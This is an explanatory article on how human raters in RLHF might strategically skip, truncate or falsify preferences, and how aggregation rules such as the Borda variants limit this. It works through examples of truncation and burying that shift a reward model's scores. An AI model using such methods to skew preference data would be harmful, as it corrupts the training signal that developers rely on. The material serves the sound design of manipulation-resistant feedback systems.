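# Skipped and partial ratings in human feedback: strategic omission and the aggregation rules that limit it

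## Ballots, blanks and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Raters, or annotators, read responses to a prompt and report which they prefer. A developer fits a second model, the reward model, to those reports so that it gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Many raters contribute, and they often disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one set of scores to conflicting judgments is a form of preference aggregation, the problem that voting theorists study.

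Raters may skip responses, rank only their favourites or decline to choose between two answers. Voters also leave ballots incomplete, and voting theorists have known since the early 1980s that a voter can sometimes help a favourite win by leaving the rest of the ballot blank. The question is whether a rater can influence a reward model in the same way, and which rules for combining ratings would limit this.

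### Three kinds of feedback

A rating is a score for one response taken alone, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up. A ranking puts several responses in order. A pairwise choice picks the better of two. Developers often combine these methods. For the model comparisons in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the language model of that name, annotators first scored each of two responses from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). They then compared the two on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle.

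Pairwise choice is the most common basis for training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some early work recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so no way to report a tie. Training then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which response won. Rankings and ratings, the other two kinds of feedback, are usually converted to pairs as well. A ranking of three responses contains three comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from ratings, the highest-rated response to a prompt is paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

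The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the chance that a rater prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Lambert notes that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In practice, the developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the response that the rater chose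 leads by two points, the penalty is 0.13. If it trails by two, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order.

A comparison that nobody answered adds no penalty. The responses in it still receive scores, because the reward model scores text by extrapolating from the comparisons raters did make. Other comparisons, mostly other people's, therefore fill the gaps in one person's feedback. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the fitted scores order responses as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it is ranked above, summed over ballots. The last stage of training can enlarge small errors. Halpern and colleagues point out that when a developer optimises hard against the reward model, even a slight difference between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one response to the other.

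### Fifteen raters and the ways to misreport

Suppose that fifteen raters judge responses A, B and C to one prompt, and that these are their true opinions:

| Raters | True opinion | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, then B, then C | A | A | B |
| 4 | B, then A, then C | B | A | B |
| 6 | C first, no view between A and B | no view | C | C |
| **All 15** | | **5 to 4 for A** | **9 to 6 for A** | **9 to 6 for B** |

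A beats both B and C head to head. C has the most first places, with six to A's five and B's four, but the other nine of the fifteen like it least. Supporters of A and B agree about C but compete with each other, which tempts them to hide their opinions. If an A supporter reports anything good about B, it may keep C from winning, or it may make A lose.

A rater's ballot is everything the rater reports about a set of responses, whether as ratings, rankings or comparisons. A blank is a response left unrated or unranked, or a comparison left unanswered. Truncation means ranking only some top choices and leaving the rest blank. A bullet vote is a ballot that supports only one option, so a ranking that lists only A is both truncated and a bullet vote.

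*Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) defines the possible misreports exactly by treating an opinion as a set of pairs. Each of the five A supporters holds three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C.

- **Omission** is reporting only part of the set. An A supporter who keeps quiet about B over C omits.
- **Addition** is reporting the whole set plus pairs one does not hold. One of the six C supporters would do this by claiming to prefer A to B.
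- **Flipping** is reversing a pair. An A supporter who reports the order A, C, B has flipped B over C.

That last ballot is also an example of burying, placing a strong rival below options one likes less. Kruger and Terzopoulou match the three misreports to the witness's oath to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Flipping breaks the first part, omission the second and addition the third. Their definitions concern pairs, but with ratings, the nearest thing to omission is withholding a score one could have given.

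It is unclear whether omission counts as dishonest. Kamwa (2021), in *To What Extent Does the Model of Processing Sincere Incomplete Rankings Affect…*, follows an older literature in calling truncation "sincere", since everything on the shortened ballot is true. In that literature, the truncation paradox occurs when voters get a result they prefer by submitting only part of their sincere ranking. Kruger and Terzopoulou instead class omission as a type of lying. They add that people may find it more acceptable than outright falsehood, which could be a reason for designers to guard against it first.

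### Why a rater leaves a blank

A rater may leave a comparison blank without any strategic motive, because she has no opinion. Kruger and Terzopoulou imagine a website asking a traveller to rank three hotels. In summer she prefers the seaside hotel to the city hotel, and in winter she prefers the city hotel to the mountain hotel. She would never visit the seaside in winter or the mountains in summer, so comparing those two hotels makes no sense to her. Giving her more time or money would not produce a true answer, because she has no preference between them.

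A similar pattern appears in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Visitors called ties more often when the two models were closer in those votes (the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575), and the median tie rate among the closest pairs was 21.1%. A tie is not quite a blank, because the visitor still submits a rating. But honest indecision would produce this pattern, whereas a visitor trying to help one model would have the most reason to vote decisively when the race is close.

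Time is another reason for partial ratings. Thirty-six comparisons are a lot to ask for one prompt, and long answers take minutes to read properly. Kamwa observes that organisations often permit partial rankings because a complete ranking of many candidates can be difficult or impossible to produce.

Some interfaces allow only bullet votes. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures and records which one the user selects. Other interfaces accept a non-answer but make its meaning ambiguous. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose response A, response B, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge". The last label does not distinguish annotators who firmly believe both responses are bad from those who have no opinion of either.

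Some raters leave blanks to influence the result. They have an opinion, the time to give it and a place to record it, but withhold it because it would help a rival to the option they prefer. This is strategic omission. In the data, it looks the same as a blank left for lack of an opinion, time or a place to record it. An A supporter who hides a preference for B over C submits the same ballot as a tired A supporter who never reached that comparison. A rule that penalises blanks to deter strategic omission therefore also penalises raters who left them for other reasons. Outsiders can seldom check how common any of these reasons is. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

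### What a rater stands to gain

Voting theory starts from people who care who wins. For raters that needs an argument.

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. A hired worker paid by the piece wants to work fast and keep the job, and perhaps has no interest in how the trained model behaves. Developers may also check the worker's ratings against answers they wrote themselves, in which case the worker does best by guessing what the developer wants. If this worker leaves blanks, the cause is more likely haste than strategy. Volunteers on comparison sites earn nothing from their ratings, though some may have a favourite company. Other users do gain from what the trained model says, such as an activist who wants a political question answered a certain way or a seller who wants a product recommended.

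The formal work on strategic raters describes people who care how the final model behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each labeler a private reward function and assume the labeler wants the final model to score well on it. They mention labelers who misreport to amplify narratives they favour. This describes activists reasonably well but fits most contract workers poorly, so the results are most relevant where developers invite feedback from people with a stake in the model's behaviour.

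The role the developer gives annotators also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about facts or community opinion, or share authority over what the system does. In the first role, a rater's own wishes are irrelevant. In the third, annotators resemble a small legislature, and Coyne suggests asking them questions such as whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. A rater who reads that question knows that the answer is meant to count toward a decision. The most democratic role is therefore, plausibly, also the one that gives raters the most reason to answer tactically.

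### Strategyproof rules and the theorems against them

A rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well for each person as any alternative, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this definition to RLHF by measuring how well a labeler does by their expected utility from the final model. In their setup, each labeler must choose one of the two options in every comparison on a fixed list, so labelers cannot misreport by leaving a blank.

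Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proves the more general of two theorems that show how rare strategyproof rules are. It covers any procedure that turns participants' actions, such as rankings, grades, ticks or blanks, into an outcome without using chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and no participant can dictate the result, then at least one participant could have preferences for which no single ballot is best against everything the others might do.

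The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, is the version for ranked ballots. It applies when every voter submits a complete ranking, voters may hold any ranking, the rule picks exactly one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Because this theorem assumes complete rankings, it does not by itself cover ballots with gaps, but Gibbard's theorem does.

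The example of the fifteen raters shows why no ballot is always best. Each rater may approve any number of responses, and the response with the most approvals wins. One rater prefers A, then B, then C. If the other fourteen ballots leave A and B tied with C well behind, approving only A makes A win, while approving both A and B preserves the tie. If those ballots instead leave B and C tied with A well behind, approving both A and B makes B win, while approving only A leaves the tie-break to decide between B and C. The rater's best ballot therefore depends on the other ballots, which the rater usually cannot know.

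Relaxing a condition can make strategyproof rules possible. Simple majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible outcomes. Drawing one rater at random and adopting that person's favourite is also strategyproof, because a ballot matters only when its author is drawn. Restricting the opinions raters can hold also works in some cases. For example, if responses lie along a line from terse to wordy, and everyone prefers responses nearer to a personal ideal, then choosing the median ideal gives nobody a reason to lie. Pairwise feedback does not fall under the two-outcome exception, even though each question offers two responses, because the reward model pools answers across many responses and prompts. A rater's answer about B and C can therefore change B's score relative to A's.

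A reward model also produces a set of scores, whereas both theorems concern a single outcome. One could apply Gibbard's theorem by treating each possible ranking as an outcome. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) studies rules that output rankings directly. It proves that with three or more options, every rule that awards points by position on the ballot, including Borda, has an infinite "incentive ratio", a measure of how much a voter can multiply their utility by misreporting. The proof uses a voter who gets zero utility from the honest result and positive utility after lying, so the ratio is infinite even if the gain is small. None of these theorems shows that leaving blanks is the misreport that benefits a voter, since that depends on how a rule treats blanks.

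## How aggregation rules count a blank

An aggregation rule must either fill each empty cell with a number or leave the cell out. Suppose a rater sees responses A, B and C and reports only on B. She might give B a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, rank B first and leave the others unranked, or click B when asked for the best response. The table shows how common conventions treat the blanks for A and C. In the imputed row, other raters' average ratings are 4 for A and 2 for C.

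| Form | How the rule treats the blanks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Lowest grade | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rating | Abstention | no score | 5 | no score |
| Rating | Neutral default | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Rating | Imputed from other ratings | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ranking, in points | Pessimistic Borda | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking, in points | Averaged Borda | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ranking, in points | Optimistic Borda | 1 | 2 | 1 |
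| Pairs, in wins | All three comparisons missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs, in wins | A and C lose to B, A against C missing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs, in wins | A and C lose to B, A against C tied | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Blank ratings

*Blanks (Xs)*, a web page in favor of range voting (elections in which voters score each candidate), includes an example in which three of five voters give a candidate, Alice, scores of 9, 15 and 72, and the other two leave her blank. If blanks count as abstentions, her result is the average of the three scores, 32. If each blank counts as zero, her average falls to 19.2. If each counts as 50, about the middle of a scale from 0 to 99, it rises to 39.2. So a neutral default helps candidates who score below the middle and hurts those who score above it.

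Some election designers count a blank as the lowest grade to keep unknown candidates from winning. Under STAR Voting, voters score candidates from 0 to 5, blanks count as zeros, and the two candidates with the highest totals go to a runoff. Its promoters argue that averaging only the scores given would give a little-known candidate with a few strong supporters an unfair advantage over a well-known one with many more. *Legislatures Elected by Evaluative Proportional Representation (EPR)* proposes verbal grades from "Excellent" to "Reject" and counts every ungraded candidate as a "Reject". Voters may not expect blanks to count against a candidate. In the Fedora Project discussion *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, one side points out that range voting normally lets voters express no opinion, and the other replies that this election used a variant that sums scores and treats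 blanks as zeros.

Counting a blank as the lowest grade makes sense if the rater read the response and thought it worthless. If she never reached it, the rule records a low grade she never gave, and responses that fewer people read end up with lower totals. A developer could reduce this error by applying the rule only to responses that appeared on the rater's screen, though she may not have read all of them.

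The case for abstention in *Blanks (Xs)* rests on an analogy with dice. Someone rolls 5,000 dice, 4,000 of them end up under the couch, and the task is to estimate the total. Scaling up from the 1,000 visible dice gives a far better estimate than counting the hidden ones as zero. The analogy works because the number a die shows has no influence on whether it rolls under the couch. Statisticians say that such data are missing completely at random. A weaker condition, missing at random, lets the pattern of blanks depend on the ratings people gave but not on the ones they withheld. If $R$ records which ratings are present, $X$ is the full set of ratings and $X^{obs}$ is the part that people reported, the condition is

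$$P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X^{obs})$$

If ratings are missing at random, and the model of which ratings are left blank shares no parameters with the model of the ratings themselves, a developer can fit the ratings model by maximum likelihood to the reported ratings alone without biasing the result.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) checked this condition with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Of the 5,400 users in the main analysis, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 37% said they rated songs they felt neutral about infrequently or less often, compared with 10% for songs they hated and under 1% for songs they loved. The researchers then gave each user ten randomly chosen songs to rate. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs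 users had chosen to rate. When a user had rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings mostly agreed, so a change of mood or scale is unlikely to explain the difference.

These results are evidence against plain abstention, but they do not favour a single replacement. The survey answers suggest that a user who hears a song and skips the rating often feels neutral about it, which supports a neutral default. But the low ratings for random songs suggest that users would probably have rated the songs they never heard lower, since they could steer LaunchCast towards music they liked. Marlin and colleagues got better predictions for the random songs by adding an explicit model of how opinions affect the decision to rate. This requires some data on the opinions people normally withhold, which the random songs supplied.

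Averaging can also let a little-known candidate win with top scores from only a few friends and family. *Blanks (Xs)* proposes barring any candidate whose total score is less than half the highest total. Contributors to *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system* (2015), an online discussion, suggest gentler corrections. One correction fills each blank with the candidate's average multiplied by the share of voters who gave a score. Alice's blanks would each become 19.2, and her average 26.9. Another adds a fixed number of zero votes to every candidate. With ten added zeros, a single score of 99 gives an average of 9, while a thousand scores averaging 70 still give 69.3. Regularised medians similarly pull options with few ratings towards a default.

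A neutral default treats a blank as a middling opinion, so it needs a scale with a clear middle. VoteKit, a software package that simulates elections, discards scores of zero, according to its documentation page *Score-based Voting*. A zero and a blank are therefore identical, and both are the worst possible score on a scale from 0 to 5 but neutral on a scale that allows negative scores. Moving the zero may also change how people vote. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018) asked participants during the 2012 French presidential election to score candidates on several scales, including (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). These two scales differ only by a constant, but they found that the scales in the experiment were not linearly equivalent. A designer therefore cannot assume that relabelling the middle grade as zero will leave the other scores unchanged.

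Imputation replaces the blank with a prediction. If the prediction is the average of other raters' scores for the same response, the result is identical to abstention. For example, adding two scores of 32 leaves Alice's average at 32. Imputation makes a difference only when it uses other information, such as the rater's own scores for similar responses. It then assumes that those scores predict the missing one well. That assumption fails if the rater skipped this response because it was unlike the others, or to hide their view of it. Each convention also changes what a strategic rater can gain by skipping a rival, since a withheld score affects a sum, an average and a median differently.

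### Unranked options in the Borda count

In a Borda count with *m* options, first place on a full ranking earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place 0. If a ballot ranks only *k* options, the rule needs a score for the rest. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, compare three versions, all of which give the ranked options their usual points, from *m* − 1 down to *m* − *k*. They differ in what each unranked option receives:

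- **Pessimistic Borda** gives 0, as if every unranked option were last.
- **Optimistic Borda** gives *m* − *k* − 1, as if every unranked option came directly after the last ranked one.
- **Averaged Borda** gives (*m* − *k* − 1)/2, the mean of the points for the places left over.

When a rater ranks only two of nine responses, those two get 8 and 7 points. Each of the seven blanks gets 0, 6 or 3 points, depending on the aggregation rule.

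Three versions of Borda can give three different results from the same three ballots over four options. Suppose one voter ranks A first and B second, another ranks only B, and a third ranks all four in the order C, D, A, B. Pessimistic Borda elects B, with 5 points to A's 4 and C's 3. Under optimistic Borda, A and C tie on 6 points, and B has 5. Under averaged Borda, A and B tie on 5, and C has 4.5.

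Real elections can also turn on the convention. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, examine the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House, in which Sarah Vance faced Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance had 52% of first places and beat each rival head to head. Of her 4,960 supporters, 3,907 ranked nobody else, whereas 1,708 of Flora's 4,208 did so. Their ballot counts give these totals on a scale of 2, 1 and 0:

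| Convention | Vance | Flora | Bryant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Borda | **10,343** | 9,336 | 3,138 |
| Averaged Borda | 11,259.5 | **11,352** | 5,945.5 |
| Optimistic Borda | 12,176 | **13,368** | 8,753 |

Averaging gives Flora half a point for each ballot cast for Vance alone, and these half points were enough to defeat Vance. Such cases are uncommon. Fox and Bruyns ran five variants of Borda, two of them with steeper point scales, on 421 American elections, and all five elected the same candidate in 384. The choice of variant may matter more often with rater data, because a rater who sees a handful of responses leaves almost all the others blank.

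Papers use different names for these rules, and some rules that look different are equivalent. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) uses "round up" for pessimistic Borda and "round down" for a family that includes the modified Borda count. Under the modified count, the last option on a partial ballot gets 1 point, the one above it gets 2, and so on, while unranked options get 0. The ballot naming only B then gives 1 point to B and 0 to A and C. This looks like pessimistic Borda but always elects the same winners as optimistic Borda. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) explain in *Voting with Partial Orders* that adding the same number to every option's score on one type of ballot cannot change who wins. Here, adding 1 turns the scores of 0, 1 and 0 into the optimistic Borda scores of 1, 2 and 1. The modified count is also the oldest of these rules, as Emerson (2013)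 reports in *The original Borda count and partial voting* that Borda himself suggested 1 point for the last preference a voter casts. The choice of formula also affects a voter's incentive to truncate.

Shifting the scale can change the winner if the shift applies to ranked options but not to blanks. One of Fox and Bruyns's variants gives 1 point for last place and 0 for a blank, so a blank is worse than last. A 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, had only two candidates, so ranking one of them gave the same information as ranking both. Aguilar had 11,902 first places to Thomas's 11,358. But more of Thomas's supporters ranked only one candidate, and under this variant Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226. If last place and a blank both get 0, Aguilar wins. Terzopoulou and Endriss's form of pessimistic Borda uses this safer scale, as does the version in *Candidate Moderation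 under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), a study of American elections.

### The axioms that separate the versions

Terzopoulou and Endriss look for axioms, general requirements on a voting rule, that only one version of Borda meets. They begin with four that together force a rule to award points by position on the ballot:

- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
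- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options alike.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups would have some winners in common, the combined group elects exactly those.
- **Continuity:** enough copies of one group's ballots can outweigh any other group.

Two more axioms narrow the field to a group of rules called the Borda class, in which ranked options get the usual points and unranked options all get an equal, lower score. The two axioms don't determine what that lower score is. Monotonicity requires that if a winning option swaps places with one ranked above it on some ballot, it becomes the only winner. Top-cancellation applies to a set of options that every ballot ranks strictly above all the others. If each pair of options in the set ties head to head, then either all of them win or none does.

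One more axiom settles how a blank counts. Let *s* be the score that A and C each receive on the ballot that names only B.

**Bot-indifference** leads to pessimistic Borda. It requires that the number of options sharing the bottom of a ballot with A not affect how A does. (Formally, this applies when an option moves up from the bottom and does not win as a result.) Suppose the rater adds C in second place. The ballot now amounts to a full ranking with A alone at the bottom, so A scores 0. Since C's move should not affect A, A must have scored 0 before as well, so *s* = 0.

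**Dom-power** leads to optimistic Borda. Under this rule, adding one more option below those a voter has already ranked should not change whether any option above it wins. If the rater adds C in second place, C scores 1. The ballot already placed B above C, so C should gain nothing on B. C must therefore have scored 1 while blank, so *s* = 1.

**Full-cancellation** leads to averaged Borda. It requires all options to win if every pair ties head to head. For example, suppose two ballots name only B, one ranks A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B. Every pair ties. B gets 4 points from the two short ballots and none from the others, while A and C each get 2*s* + 3, where *s* is the score a short ballot gives each option it leaves out. All three totals must be equal, so *s* = 0.5. Terzopoulou and Endriss's proof gives the corresponding result for any number of options.

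All three demands sound reasonable, and no version in the Borda class meets more than one of them. A designer can learn from the proofs what each version commits her to, but she still has to decide which one fits her raters. Pessimistic scores suit a rater who lists everything she finds acceptable and rejects the rest. Averaged scores equal the mean over every possible order of the unranked options, so they suit a rater who doesn't know how those options compare, but not one who knows the order and hides it. Optimistic scores are the hardest to justify as a guess about opinions, since they put seven unranked responses in third place at once.

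Fox and Bruyns also prove that averaged Borda, like Borda with full rankings, never elects an option that loses to every other option head to head. They count every full ballot twice and replace each partial ballot with two full ones that list the unranked options in opposite orders. This doubles all scores and keeps head-to-head losers as losers, so the result for full rankings applies. The other versions lack this guarantee. In Terzopoulou and Endriss's example, four voters name only A, and five others rank A last among four options. Pessimistic Borda elects A with 12 points to 10 for each rival, although A loses every comparison by five to four. Fox and Bruyns give a similar example for the modified count, and hence for optimistic Borda.

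### Unanswered comparisons

With pairwise data, a rule can treat an unanswered comparison as missing, as a tie, or as a loss for the option the rater left out. Endriss and Fioravanti describe a user who prefers Instagram to Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but cannot compare Uber with any of them, so Uber has no wins and no losses. Ranking the apps by wins puts Uber at the bottom with TikTok and Yahoo. Ranking them by fewest losses puts it at the top with Instagram and Gmail, and ranking them by wins minus losses puts it in the middle with Facebook.

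Terzopoulou and Endriss show that, on partial rankings, counting wins gives pessimistic Borda and counting losses gives optimistic Borda. Counting wins minus losses gives averaged Borda, as does giving each side of an unranked pair half a win. A designer who tallies only wins has therefore chosen the pessimistic convention for blanks, even if she didn't intend to. Another of their formulas scores an option by how many options it is at least as good as. This gives optimistic Borda if the voter considers the unranked options equally good, and pessimistic Borda if she has not compared them.

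All of these versions assume that anything a voter ranked beats anything she did not. This is plausible when she has seen every option and listed her favourites, but wrong when she ran out of time after reading the first two of nine long answers. For such cases, Terzopoulou and Endriss had earlier proposed "shortsighted" Borda, which gives unranked options the same points as the last ranked one. A ballot naming only B then gives all three responses 2 points and has no effect, as if every comparison were missing. This avoids penalizing unread responses, but it also discards the opinion of a rater who read all three and liked only B.

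A missing comparison adds nothing to the loss of a Bradley–Terry reward model. A tie that counts as half a win for each side adds 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart, so it pulls the scores together. Among the fifteen raters described earlier, A leads B by 5 to 4, and the six C supporters left the comparison blank. If those six comparisons are treated as missing, the model puts A's score 0.22 above B's on that pair alone. If they count as ties, the split becomes 8 to 7 and the gap shrinks to 0.13. The smaller gap is right if the six read both responses and found them equally good, but if they skipped the question, it understates how clearly the raters who answered preferred A.

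## Strategic truncation of ranked ballots

Pessimistic Borda gives no points to an unranked response, so a rater can withhold points from a second choice by leaving it unranked. Among the fifteen raters, this matters most to the four who prefer B, then A, then C. The six C supporters name only C because they have no view between A and B. With honest ballots, A wins with 14 points to B's 13 and C's 12, and four of A's points come from B's supporters, who rank A second. If all four name only B, A drops to 10 points and B wins with 13 to C's 12, though B would also win if only two of them did so.

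This is an instance of the truncation paradox. A's five supporters can shorten their ballots too, so there are four cases if each camp acts together:

| | B's four also rank A | B's four name only B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's five also rank B** | **A 14**, B 13, C 12 | A 10, **B 13**, C 12 |
| **A's five name only A** | **A 14**, B 8, C 12 | A 10, B 8, **C 12** |

When both camps truncate, the winner is C, which all nine of them like least. Each camp would therefore like to truncate while the other ranks honestly. Naming only B gives B the best chance of winning but does little to stop C, so if B's supporters expect A's supporters to name only A, they do best to rank A second. Once B's supporters have truncated, A's supporters can only make things worse by truncating too.

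According to a history of voting theory that Narodytska and Walsh cite in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, the French Academy abandoned the Borda count partly because members had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists. Kamwa reports that Kiribati still uses the pessimistic convention, as does Slovenia for the seats it reserves for its Hungarian and Italian minorities.

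### The Burr dilemma

The political scientist Jack Nagel described the same standoff in approval voting, where voters may support any number of candidates but cannot rank them. Smith and Smith, who prefer range voting, quote his description from *The Burr Dilemma in Approval Voting* (2007). If two candidates appeal to the same group of voters and everyone in the group approves both, the two can at best tie. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters to approve nobody else, but if both succeed, a third candidate may beat them.

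The fifteen raters fit this description. If the nine who dislike C approve both A and B, A and B tie with 9 approvals each and C has 6. If B's four supporters then approve only B, B wins with 9 to C's 6 and A's 5. If A's five supporters also approve only A, C wins with 6 to A's 5 and B's 4. Borda lets raters rank A and B against each other, which breaks the tie, but a rater can still widen the gap by leaving the second choice blank.

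Nagel named the dilemma after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the United States presidential election of 1800. Each member of the Electoral College cast two votes of equal weight. The candidate with the most votes would become president, and the runner-up vice-president. All 73 Republican electors voted for both Jefferson and Burr, although the party wanted Jefferson as president. Some could have dropped Burr to prevent the tie, but that risked provoking Burr's friends into dropping Jefferson, which might have let the Federalist John Adams win.

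The election of 1800 is an imperfect example of strategic blanks. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* points out that electors were limited to two votes, whereas approval voting sets no limit. They also had to use both, so an elector who dropped Burr would have had to name someone else. Smith and Smith add that no spiral of retaliation occurred in 1800, since Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of Adams. They think Portugal's 1986 presidential election would have been a better candidate for such a spiral, had it used approval voting. Nagel explains why voters have an incentive to withhold votes, and some electors in 1800 may have done so for that reason.

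### Changing what a blank is worth

Under optimistic Borda, a ballot naming only B gives 2 points to B and 1 each to A and C. With honest ballots from all fifteen raters, A has 20 points, B 19 and C 12. If B's four supporters name only B, the totals are A 20, B 19 and C 16. A still gets one point from each of them, so the only change is that C gains four points.

They can still win by lying. If they report B, then C, then A, B keeps its 19 points while A falls to 16, tied with C. This tactic, called burying, works because a full ranking still lets them put a rival last. Optimistic Borda thus removes the incentive to leave A blank but not the incentive to rank it falsely. Some raters who would willingly skip a response may be reluctant to rank it below one they dislike, but the rule doesn't prevent them from doing so.

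Averaged Borda falls between the two. Honest ballots give A 17 points, B 16 and C 12. When B's supporters truncate, each gives A half a point instead of one, and B wins with 16 to A's 15 and C's 14.

Kamwa proves that the optimistic convention prevents profitable truncation under every rule that awards points by position and picks the highest total. Suppose some voters rank *y* above the current winner *x* and want *y* to win. If they stop ranking after *y* but before *x*, *y* keeps its points and *x* gets the score of the first vacant place. That score is at least as high as the one *x* had, so *y* cannot catch up. If they stop before *y*, both candidates get the same score from these voters, so *y* loses any lead it had on their ballots.

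Kamwa also calculates how often, with three candidates and a very large electorate, some group of voters could get a winner it prefers by truncating its ballots while everyone else votes honestly. The calculation treats every possible division of voters among the six full rankings as equally likely.

| Rule | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Antiplurality (a point for every place but last) | 75.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
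| Borda, eliminating the lowest scorer | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Borda, eliminating all below average | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The rules in the last two rows eliminate candidates by Borda score and, if two remain, compare them head to head. Optimistic scoring does not prevent strategic truncation under these rules. Voters who prefer *y*, then *x*, then *z* can truncate their ballots to raise *z*'s score, so that *x* is eliminated in the first round and *y* faces a weaker opponent in the second.

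These percentages measure how often opportunities arise in an artificial population of elections, not how often real voters would find or use them. A group that tried might also provoke the kind of retaliation that made C win. Comparing the columns is more informative than any single figure. For plain Borda, averaging roughly halves the opportunities and the optimistic convention removes them.

### Which misreports a scoring rule can block

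Truncation is only one way to omit a preference. A rater answering pairwise questions can skip any of them, including the comparison between her two favourites. Kruger and Terzopoulou therefore study ballots made up of any set of pairwise preferences that contains no cycles. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C need not prefer A to C.

The analysis covers positional scoring rules. These give each option a score based only on its place in the pattern of pairs on a ballot, add the scores over all ballots and elect the option with the highest total. Options can tie. The manipulators may be one person or a group of any size with identical preferences, which covers a user who opens several accounts.

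A single inequality determines whether such a rule is safe. Let *s* be the scores on the honest ballot and *s′* the scores on the misreport. For every pair in which the rater truly prefers *x* to *y*, the rule must satisfy

$$s(x)-s(y) \ge s'(x)-s'(y)$$

In words, a voter's misreport must never widen the lead her ballot gives a preferred option over a less preferred one. Pessimistic Borda violates this condition when a B supporter truncates, because B's lead over A grows from one point to two. Optimistic Borda satisfies it for truncation, because B's lead over A stays at one point and the other two leads on her ballot shrink. It violates the condition for burying, which widens B's lead over A to two points.

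Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that the inequality is both sufficient and necessary. Sufficiency is straightforward: if no misreport can widen the lead of *x* over *y* on any manipulator's ballot, none can turn a defeat for *x* by *y* into a victory. For necessity, suppose that an honest ballot gives *x* a lead of *g* and that some misreport gives it a larger lead, *h*. Take two raters with the honest ballot, a third whose ballot is the honest one with *x* and *y* swapped, and a fourth whose ballot is the misreport with *x* and *y* swapped. Over the four ballots, *x* leads by

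$$g+g-g-h = g-h,$$

which is negative, so *y* is ahead. If the first two switch to the misreport, the lead becomes $h+h-g-h = h-g$, and *x* is ahead. Adding enough other ballots that keep *x* and *y* level, and far above everything else, makes this difference decide the winner.

The inequality also shows a gap in the optimistic convention. On partial rankings, optimistic Borda amounts to scoring options by how few losses they have. If the same scoring is applied to arbitrary pairs, a voter can gain by omitting a true preference without truncating a ranking. For example, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C may think A has no chance and want B to beat C. She reports A over C and B over C but skips the question about A and B. B then has no losses instead of one, while C still has two, which doubles the lead her ballot gives B over C.

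Kruger and Terzopoulou compare four scoring rules:

| Rule | Score of an option | Misreports it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | The number of options it beats | None |
| Veto | 1 if it beats anything, otherwise 0 | Addition |
| Stepwise | One more than any option it beats, except that options on a closed loop of comparisons score the same | Addition and flipping, alone or together |
| Cumulative | 1 plus the scores of all the options it beats, or 0 if it beats none | Omission |

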